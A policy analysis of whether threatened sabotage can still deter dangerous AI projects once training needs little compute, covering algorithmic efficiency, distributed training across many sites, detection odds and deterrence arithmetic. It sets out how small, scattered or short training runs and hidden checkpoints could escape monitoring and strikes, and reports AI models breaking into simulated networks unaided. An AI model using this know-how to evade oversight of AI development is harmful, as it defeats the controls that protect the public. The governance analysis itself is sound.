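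MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some developer has reached it. This is the more relevant measure for a small project that follows a large one. One analysis of the data gives the 60-fold annual fall in the title, while the median trend is 16-fold. The prediction for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

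The table depends heavily on which rate in this range is right. If developers first reach a dangerous capability with 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute required falls tenfold a year, others can reach it with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years and 10²² after four. If the compute required only halves each year, reaching 10²⁴ takes almost 7 years and reaching 10²² takes more than 13.

Small projects may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Earlier researchers estimated that algorithmic improvements made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements to see where the gains came from. Even after adding figures from other studies, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

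Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind modern LLMs, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all improvements. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which both help more in larger runs, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they suggest that algorithms may have improved 20-fold, less than hardware did over a similar period.

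This makes it less likely that today's methods will ever produce a dangerous AI on a laptop, but it is less reassuring about the sizes in the table. Gundlach and colleagues' large example, a 2023 run, used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which about a dozen H100s could do in a month. A 10²⁴ FLOP run is well above that, so it should get the large gains too, although some future improvements may only help at still larger sizes. The figures are uncertain because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

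Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress may come from better training data, some of it produced by other models. In distillation, engineers use a large model's output to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of that model's training compute. Distillation only works once someone has trained the larger model, so a small project could use it to catch up with a published model but would find it harder to get ahead of the frontier.

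In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have yielded perhaps a tenfold gain, not counting the Transformer itself. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000, roughly 600 times less. He tentatively splits that reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips. He takes this as modest support for his view that researchers quickly approach the limits of any one method. If so, the cost of training LLMs may not fall very far, and a dramatic reduction would have to come from a new method.

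### The falling price of running a model

Roodman and Bye found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

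This is the price of inference, which can fall even if training needs as much compute as before. A company may spend more than ever on a large model, then distill it into a small one that is cheap to run. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason models have become more efficient to run. Prices also depend on competition and on how much money companies are willing to lose. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and other colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year.

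The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't apply to the table of training runs. It matters more after training, when someone has the weights and wants to run many copies.

### Why discovery may still need a large site

AI companies act as if compute is as important as ever. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

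This spending is good evidence that the companies know of no cheap way to advance the frontier. It is weaker evidence that a capability will stay expensive once someone has reached it. A company that finds a more efficient method has a strong incentive to use it on all its chips, so efficiency and spending can rise together.

Finding the method may also take far more compute than using it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important improvement can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may not recognize it until they try it at scale. The better balance between model size and data is an example. Byrnes suggests that researchers took years to find it partly because the search required many huge training runs. If perfecting a new method took 100 trial runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the largest run in the table. Anyone who then learned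 the method could train a system with a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

An attack on large sites could therefore slow the discovery but do almost nothing to stop imitators. Byrnes thinks the discovery will come through researchers who test ideas on toy models and publish their results online. That work takes very little hardware, so if he is right, an attack might not even slow the discovery.

### The hardware already in circulation

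If someone finds a way to build dangerous AI with little compute, the method will be harder to contain the later it appears, because there will be more hardware capable of using it. Sales give a rough estimate of the current stock. Epoch AI says Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies for Google, in the third quarter of 2026. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, total sales to date are about five times the latest quarter's sales. If Broadcom's TPUs made up between a quarter and a half of the market, buyers worldwide bought 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that quarter and now have 20 to 40 million, less any that have worn out.

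The market share is an assumption, so the true figure could lie outside that range. But even if the estimate were far off, the stock would still greatly exceed what a small project needs. A stock of 30 million chips would be enough for about 31,000 simultaneous 10²⁴ runs, each using 960 chips. Colossus 2 holds only 5% of that stock. Most of the chips belong to large companies that keep them in use, and governments may restrict who can own them, but a small project would need only 960.

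The total stock of AI chips is rising quickly. Even if sales stopped growing and stayed at 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the stock would pass 100 million in about three years. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for five years, a site that now costs $50 million would cost about $7 million.

These figures leave out most of the gaming GPUs that Byrnes has in mind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. That doesn't show that anyone could train such a model on a consumer GPU, but if Byrnes's algorithm exists, people already have the machines it needs at home.

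Byrnes would still prefer the discovery to come later, because researchers need time to learn how to make such a system safe. He thinks they must do that work before the new method looks important to anyone, since he expects superintelligence within two years of that point, and perhaps within a week.

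## Can training be spread over many small sites?

A training run could escape notice because it needs little compute in total, or because its owner spreads a lot of compute across many sites. Marin, an open research project, shows how small a serious run can already be. In August 2026 its engineers began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active at a time. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) gave an expected training time of about three months. According to the Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026), the run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips. Those racks hold 792 chips and draw roughly 2 megawatts, so they would fit in one modest building.

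Distributed training means doing one training run on hardware at several sites. It matters most for runs too big to go unnoticed at a single site. A developer who could do 10²⁶ FLOP on thousands of scattered machines would not need the 135-megawatt site that such a run would otherwise require.

### Why chips need fast links

In every step of ordinary training, each chip takes part of a batch of data and uses it to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's weights should change. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update before the next step. The gradient has one number for every weight, and a large run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips must also exchange intermediate results during each step.

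Data centers have special cabling for this traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte per second, which is thousands of times slower than the links between servers.

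Ordinary training also stalls if a single chip fails, because no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the last one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a checkpoint. Avraham and colleagues point out that this doesn't work if machines leave every few minutes and their owners may never reconnect them.

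### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that lets groups of chips train mostly on their own. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
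3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends off the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

If M sites start from the weights θ, and site m ends with θₘ, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ). Subtracting Δ from θ gives the average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the next update. With eight groups of chips, their method performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

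Later versions also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the largest change in every 64 and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each change sent took 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for the position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed value. This made the message about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14).

Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate the bandwidth problem. This Chinese model has 671 billion weights and took about 235,000 steps to train. At 32 bits per weight, a site with a 60-megabit-per-second connection would need about 8 days to send its gradient and receive the average. The table extends the example to less frequent and smaller exchanges.

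| What each site exchanges | Number of exchanges | Time for each | Total time communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full gradient at every step | 235,000 | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| The full changes every 500 steps | 470 | 8 days | 10 years |
| Changes compressed 146-fold, every 500 steps | 470 | 80 minutes | 26 days |

The last row is optimistic. The Covenant sites exchanged changes every 30 steps, and at that rate the total would be about 14 months. Each site in that run also had to download every other site's changes, so its traffic grew with the number of sites. But the example shows that a home connection doesn't rule out training a very large model, if the home has a machine able to hold it.

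### Companies that link their own campuses

Large companies already train across several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, using a variant of DiLoCo and links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

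The main reason to spread training over many sites is electricity, since few places can supply several gigawatts. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. With 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber, the sites could exchange full gradients at every step in about a quarter of a second, compared with almost 5 seconds to process each batch. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because several sites mean more permits and harder engineering.

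A project like this would be easy to see, since even the smallest of the 23 sites would cost about $11 billion and be much larger than the sites that satellite searches tend to miss. Spreading out the training removes the visible target only if it uses a network of many small machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, therefore treats companies that link their own clusters separately from communities that train models over the internet.

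Linked campuses could still make a run harder to stop. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated 2.4 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. The chips spent 40% of their time on useful work when they ran as a single group that shrank to work around failures, and 86% when they were divided into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another. The team was concerned with hardware faults, and a bombed campus would be a much bigger loss than any of these, but the remaining groups could in principle carry on in the same way.

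### The largest runs over the internet

The table shows three training runs that developers have completed over the internet. Its FLOP totals use the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time, with 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time |
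| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines | 63% of a centralized run's efficiency |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the three. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as many tokens. So spreading out the training doesn't seem to have hurt the model much, though Llama 2 dates from 2023. An earlier internet run, Consilience, produced a 40-billion-weight model that scored 24.2%, about what guessing would score, since each question has four choices.

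Each Covenant participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips, so amateurs with gaming computers could not have taken part. Participants probably also needed a fast connection. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds over links that uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second. But by their own compression figures, each participant had to upload about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes at that speed. The numbers would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster.

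Pluralis-8B is a closer example of training on many small machines. Avraham and colleagues trained it in 40 days with 330 contributors, most of whom used consumer GPUs. But the run used only about a twentieth of Covenant's compute.

xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run as of October 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest used several thousand times more compute than Covenant-72B by late 2026. At the rates used in the previous section, Colossus 2 could do all of Covenant-72B's computing in about 13 minutes.

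However, Covenant used almost half of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lifetime calculation's central guess for human-level AI. A network not much bigger than Covenant's could reach that total, but a developer who knew the right method would have little reason to use one, because about 460 H100s in one building could have done Covenant's computing in a month. Distributed training would matter more if a dangerous system needed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. No training run over the internet has come near those amounts.

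### Bandwidth, memory and unreliable machines

Many homes still lack the bandwidth to take part. After testing simulated connections, Avraham and colleagues set a minimum of 200 megabits per second for Pluralis-8B, more than three times the typical home upload speed. They also wanted messages to travel between machines and back within 80 milliseconds, which favors participants who live fairly close together.

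Memory is an obstacle especially for DiLoCo, because each site must hold the whole model. Even at 16 bits each, 72 billion weights need 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming GPU, and training must store several more numbers for every weight. Avraham and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their model into seven consecutive stages and giving each machine only one. The machines then had to pass data between stages constantly instead of once every few hundred steps, so the team compressed that data about a hundredfold. This approach may suit larger models, since Epoch AI notes that widening a model's layers increases computation faster than the traffic between them.

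Adding sites also makes each one less useful. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. This is less favorable than the original DiLoCo result. If the trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

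Machines also come and go during training. In the Pluralis run, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system kept running by sending work around missing machines, and in tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. Dishonest participants might also copy someone else's work or send changes that damage the model, especially when the project pays for contributions, as Covenant did. Covenant's organizers therefore tested whether submissions improved the model and left out the worst. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, but only 16.9 had theirs included. If those left out did as much computing as the rest, only about 65% of the network's computing time contributed to the model, well below the reported 94.5%.

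Some kinds of training avoid many of these problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and engineers train the model to produce more of the successful ones. Generating attempts is inference, so scattered machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, more than 800 machines helped train an existing 32-billion-weight model this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. This method would help a project that started from a published model more than one that had to train its own from scratch.

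### How much compute could a network gather?

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than in frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs at the time, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the network behind Covenant-72B was aiming for a model with a trillion weights.

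Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible, and its main doubt is whether anyone could gather enough machines. It uses two earlier networks to get a rough idea of the upper limit. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin, together with their buildings and power equipment, are worth about $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

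The Bitcoin figure shows how much private investors will spend on a scattered network when it pays them, but it's a weak guide to AI. A Bitcoin miner can work almost independently and earns the same reward in a garage as in a warehouse. An AI investor with $30 billion would get more from a single data center, unless the aim was to avoid using one. Folding@home seems a better guide to how much compute volunteers might offer, and even that would be about 40 times Covenant's compute.

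### Traces of coordination

Scattered machines have to find one another and agree on whose work to include, which leaves records. The Covenant participants registered on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. They uploaded their changes to commercial cloud storage, at addresses visible to everyone in the network. Lidin and colleagues could count the participants afterward from the blockchain.

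The Pluralis network depended on central services run by its developers. One checked each machine and its software before letting it join, and kept a database of accounts and the machines linked to them. Another regularly recorded which machines were present. Avraham and colleagues designed the network so that no contributor held the whole model, but the company's services saved checkpoints of it. The project also had a public website showing its progress, so an investigator could have learned that it existed without satellite images.

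An open network can therefore hide its hardware much better than it can hide its existence, because foreign intelligence services can join it like anyone else. A secret project could not recruit publicly, so it would lose most of the spare machines that make distributed training attractive.

A government could instead divide a run among its own small data centers. At the efficiency loss that Epoch AI describes, splitting a run among 100 sites would multiply the compute needed by about two and a half. A run that would take 10²⁶ FLOP at one site would then need about 240,000 H100s for a month, or 2,400 at each site. Each site would draw only 3.4 megawatts, but the government would still have to obtain all the chips and employ people to run them.

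## Why does the threat weaken when targets are small and many?

To stop an AI project by force, a state has to find it, recognize it as dangerous, destroy enough of its hardware, and keep the owner from starting again. A gigawatt data center is easy to find, and the main difficulty is that its owner can rebuild it or move the work. When the hardware is small and scattered, all four tasks get harder. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so those below are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the difficulties multiply.

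### One site or twenty

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding a large site and a 90% chance of destroying it once found. The attacker then stops the project about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855).

Now suppose the owner uses 20 small sites instead. The attacker finds each one with probability 0.5 and still destroys 90% of those it finds, so each site has a 45% chance of destruction. If the outcomes at different sites are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 with probability 0.45²⁰, or about once in nine million attempts. But it may not need to destroy them all, because the project may need more than one site to continue. The table shows how the result depends on the number of sites the project needs.

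| Surviving sites the project needs | Chance that the attack stops it |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% |

A project that needs all 20 sites is easier to stop than one housed in a single large building, because losing any one site stops it. Spreading out helps only an owner with spare capacity, which is cheap when compute requirements are low. A site that can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month costs roughly $50 million, so 20 of them would cost about $1 billion, a small fraction of what New Carlisle cost. The owner could do the whole run at every site and would need only one to survive. A 10²⁶ FLOP run split among 20 sites would be closer to the table's lower rows. Even then, losing sites might only slow the run, since an owner left with half of them could continue at half the speed.

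The calculation also assumes that the sites fail independently, which is doubtful if one organization runs them all, because someone there keeps a list of them. A one-in-five chance that an informant gave the attacker that list would raise the chance of stopping the project that needs 10 sites from 25% to about 40%, and the chance of destroying all 20 from almost nothing to about 2.4%. A well-placed informant could therefore help the attacker more than a great many satellites. But 20 unconnected groups working on the same published method would have no common list to steal.

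### Picking out the dangerous cluster

The world's AI chips could fill tens of thousands of clusters of about a thousand chips each, and an attacker has to work out which are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 such clusters exist and one is training a dangerous AI. Suppose also that an intelligence service has a test that flags a dangerous cluster 90% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time.

On average, this test would raise about 100 false alarms, from 1% of the 9,999 harmless clusters, and 0.9 true ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true. For most alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 11,000.

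An analyst could run a second test on the flagged clusters. If it was as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 45% of the clusters flagged by both tests would be dangerous, and the two tests together would catch 81% of all dangerous clusters. Unrelated errors would be hard to achieve, because an unusual but innocent project, such as a drug company's secret research, might look suspicious on every test.

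Large data centers have this problem too if dangerous training needs little compute. At the chip speeds assumed for the training runs above, Colossus 2 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about half an hour. Its location is well known, but no one could tell from satellite images when the run took place.

Jason Ross Arnold, the political scientist who wrote the AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what is only a planned national cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centers as signs of progress. He would also track new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, all of which are harder to observe from outside.

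His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers used much less money and infrastructure than American companies did for comparable models, and officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is decent evidence that spy agencies can misjudge a rival's progress, but not that they can miss a project altogether, since DeepSeek was a known company that published its models. A secret group with similar talent would have been harder to assess.

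Arnold also points out that spying to monitor a rival is hard to separate from spying to steal its methods. The distinction matters more if the method needs little compute. A stolen design for a gigawatt project helps a government that can afford to build it, but if the design needs only a thousand chips, every further leak could create another builder.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race, rather than MAIM, for such mistakes and for the wider danger of war. Even if they are right, whoever makes the threat has to distinguish between developers that comply and those that don't, because a developer that expects to be bombed either way has no reason to comply.

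### Who else gets hurt

An attacker that struck every flagged cluster in the example would hit about 100 harmless ones. Some would belong to universities, hospitals or companies in countries outside the dispute. MAIM's proponents want data centers built far from cities to limit casualties, but a cluster that draws 1.4 megawatts can fit in an ordinary commercial building. A developer trying to hide a cluster would probably choose a building in a populated area.

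The likely harm to bystanders makes the threat less believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage will succeed. Let B be the value to the attacker of stopping a dangerous project and E the harm from a strike, including retaliation, diplomatic damage and innocent deaths. The strike is worthwhile only if its chance of stopping such a project is above E/B. That chance was 86% for the single large site. It is about 0.8% for a strike on one flagged cluster, even if the attacker destroys 90% of what it aims at. E doesn't fall in proportion, because the strike could still kill people in a foreign city.

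Secrecy can also lead an attacker to hit the wrong large site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which a state hides its most advanced work and its rival mistakenly believes the work is happening at another data center. By attacking that site, the rival might start a war and leave the real project untouched.

### Copies and short training runs

Even if the attacker finds and destroys the right cluster, the owner may still have a checkpoint somewhere else. A checkpoint for a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up perhaps a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive that the owner could keep at a relative's house. The owner would then need only another thousand chips to resume training.

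A rented cluster of that size could be available within weeks, whereas the owner of a gigawatt site would struggle to find another gigawatt.

Short projects also give an attacker little time to notice them. Suppose foreign intelligence takes a year on average to discover a project, with the same chance of discovery every day. A project that spends two years on construction and a month on training has about an 88% chance of being discovered before it finishes. One that trains for 30 days in an existing building has about an 8% chance. If training takes two weeks, as Byrnes expects for brain-like AI, the chance is about 4%.

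Research takes longer than the final run, so this argument applies best to someone who already has the method. A group still looking for it might work for years, talk to colleagues and try to publish. A rival's spies could learn a lot in that time, although they would have to pick out the important project from thousands of similar ones.

Barnett and Scher point out that any sabotage regime needs security at the main AI projects to be good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. If a leaked model needs only a little more training to become dangerous, security weak enough to allow sabotage also gives many small projects a model to start from.

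### Why a cheap project is harder to deter

Sabotage that often fails could still deter someone with a lot to lose. The bet on New Carlisle can be turned around to show how often sabotage has to succeed. If a state gains G by completing its project, loses L if sabotage stops it, and expects sabotage to succeed with probability s, the threat deters only if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

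sL > (1 − s)G, which means s > G/(G + L).

If G is 100, sabotage has to succeed more than 67% of the time when L is 50, and more than 99% of the time when L is 1. With a $1 trillion prize, the attacker needs a success rate above about 96% against New Carlisle and above 99.995% against a $50 million cluster.

As targets become smaller and more numerous, an attacker succeeds less often, even though deterrence requires a higher success rate. An attacker that could stop a single large site 86% of the time would deter the state with L = 50. If the same attacker faced 20 small sites, 10 of which are enough, it would succeed 25% of the time but would need a 99% success rate to deter the state.

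*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal analysis of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the same kind of condition to explain why nuclear deterrence has worked. A state considering a nuclear first strike gains V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If it fails, it suffers D from the retaliation, and it incurs a fixed cost I in either case. It should strike only if V is greater than the break-even value, (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Because D is enormous and π is close to zero, V is rarely large enough. The paper finds no equivalent deterrent in a race to AGI, because the winner would be too dominant for anyone to retaliate.

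Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM is preemptive. But without retaliation, L consists mainly of what the sabotage itself destroys. The threat then needs a high s, and s is no longer high when the targets are small.

The builder of a cheap project can also try again. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, a builder who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance that at least one gets through. Ten attempts at $50 million each would cost $500 million, though in practice less, because the builder keeps what it learns from each one. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. The condition above suggests that a state willing to make the first attempt should be willing to make the second, unless the first changes its estimate of s.

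Governments don't always maximize expected value, and Abecassis suggests that this could help MAIM. Leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a massive investment might deter them even if the gamble had a positive expected value. He also thinks fear of a rival, domestic politics or a leader's personality could make them more willing to gamble. Risk aversion helps the attacker much less when the investment is small, because very few heads of government would be frightened of losing $50 million.

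A better reason for hope is that G might fall too. If anyone can build superintelligence with a thousand chips, the first state to do so can't count on a lasting monopoly, which accounted for much of the trillion-dollar prize. But the threshold would stay the same only if G fell about as fast as L, and someone who expected to use a short lead to disarm all rivals would have no reason to lower their estimate of G. A determined attacker could also raise L by threatening things other than the project, which would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment.

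### Builders who don't expect to be targets

These calculations treat the builder as a single government that has heard the threat and weighed it. If the hardware is cheap, there could be many builders, and some might not be governments. Suppose the threat has a 99% chance of deterring each of 100 capable groups, and each decides independently. The chance that none of them tries to build dangerous AI is about 37%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 0.004%. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organizations to be capable of building it once the right method is known.

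Some builders won't realize that the threat applies to them, so the threat will fail Abecassis's condition that the red line be clearly communicated. A researcher testing a new learning algorithm on a few dozen chips, and expecting a modest improvement, has no reason to think that a foreign intelligence service might care. If she puts her chance of being a target at 1%, she will expect even a perfect saboteur to stop her only 1% of the time.

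Hendrycks and Khoja propose early, mild sabotage. A government with its own counterintelligence service might recognize this as a warning, but a small laboratory would more likely blame the hardware and order a replacement. Public warnings would reach more people, but they would have to describe the dangerous method precisely enough for researchers to avoid it, which would also help anyone who wanted to use it.

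The threat is more effective against a company that knows exactly what it is attempting and has other business to protect. Such a company could probably build a larger site anyway, and might prefer to because it would be faster.

### If sabotage only slows a project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even against a rival that keeps racing, because it slows the work, makes protection expensive and exposes the rival's intentions. They hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states have built a system they can verify.

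For large projects this is a strong reply. A state that delays a dangerous system by two years has achieved something even if it never deters anyone. But the benefit shrinks when the project is small. Suppose a project works for U months before each successful attack and then needs R months to recover. It spends U/(U + R) of its time working. A large site that is hit after every 12 months of work, and takes 18 months to rebuild, works 40% of the time. A small project that is also hit after every 12 months of work, but can replace its chips in a month, works 92% of the time. To cut that to 50%, the attacker would have to find and hit the project after every month of work.

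Protection also costs less, because a small developer can protect itself by being inconspicuous, without bunkers or air defenses. And because it has nothing visible to fortify, other states can infer little about its intentions from its behavior. They can't treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of hostility if they don't know there is anything to inspect.

Delaying one project is also worth less if other groups can repeat the work. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, an attacker who delayed one project for a year would then face others that needed a tenth of the compute. The delay may well be worth the effort, but only if somebody uses the year to find a safer way to build the system or some other means of control.

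One defender of MAIM, commenting on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, accepted that the present situation depends on projects "requiring vast centralization of compute", but thought states should work to stay vulnerable to one another even as AI development needs less compute. States could agree to keep their chips in large sites and disclose how many they have, where the chips are and what they are used for. Governments that took part would again have visible targets, but the agreement would do little about a thousand undeclared chips. It would also replace the threat of sabotage as the main safeguard.

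### AI as an inspector

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could eventually help monitor smaller projects. Arnold replies that such tools don't yet exist and may not exist until progress toward superintelligence has passed the critical point. MAIM would then lack a way to observe these projects when it needed one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered a month later that research published since the original proposal gave "an early yet promising picture" of how AI-assisted inspection and checks on chip locations could work. This research is progress, but inspectors cannot yet use these methods on a rival's data centers.

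An AI that could read a cluster's code and records, and report only whether they broke an agreed rule, might make far fewer mistakes, including false alarms, than an analyst looking at power consumption. It could also keep commercial secrets from the inspecting government. AI systems have become much better at reading and writing software since Arnold wrote in August 2025, so a lack of technical skill may not be the obstacle for much longer.

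Inspectors, whether people or programs, would still need access, and the operators of hidden projects wouldn't offer it. If the owners of 9,999 clusters accepted inspection and one refused, the refusal would be informative. But if the dangerous cluster wasn't on the list, the inspectors would only have established that the others were harmless.

### Could AI-driven cyberattacks restore the threat?

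AI might also help the attacker directly. A state with a limited number of missiles and human hackers would struggle to attack thousands of small targets, but it would struggle less if AI could do the hacking.

The strongest evidence for this possibility comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design had been reviewed and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

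According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. At that price, attacking 10,000 networks would cost $500,000. If real networks cost a hundred times as much to break into, the total would be $50 million, about the price of one small training site.

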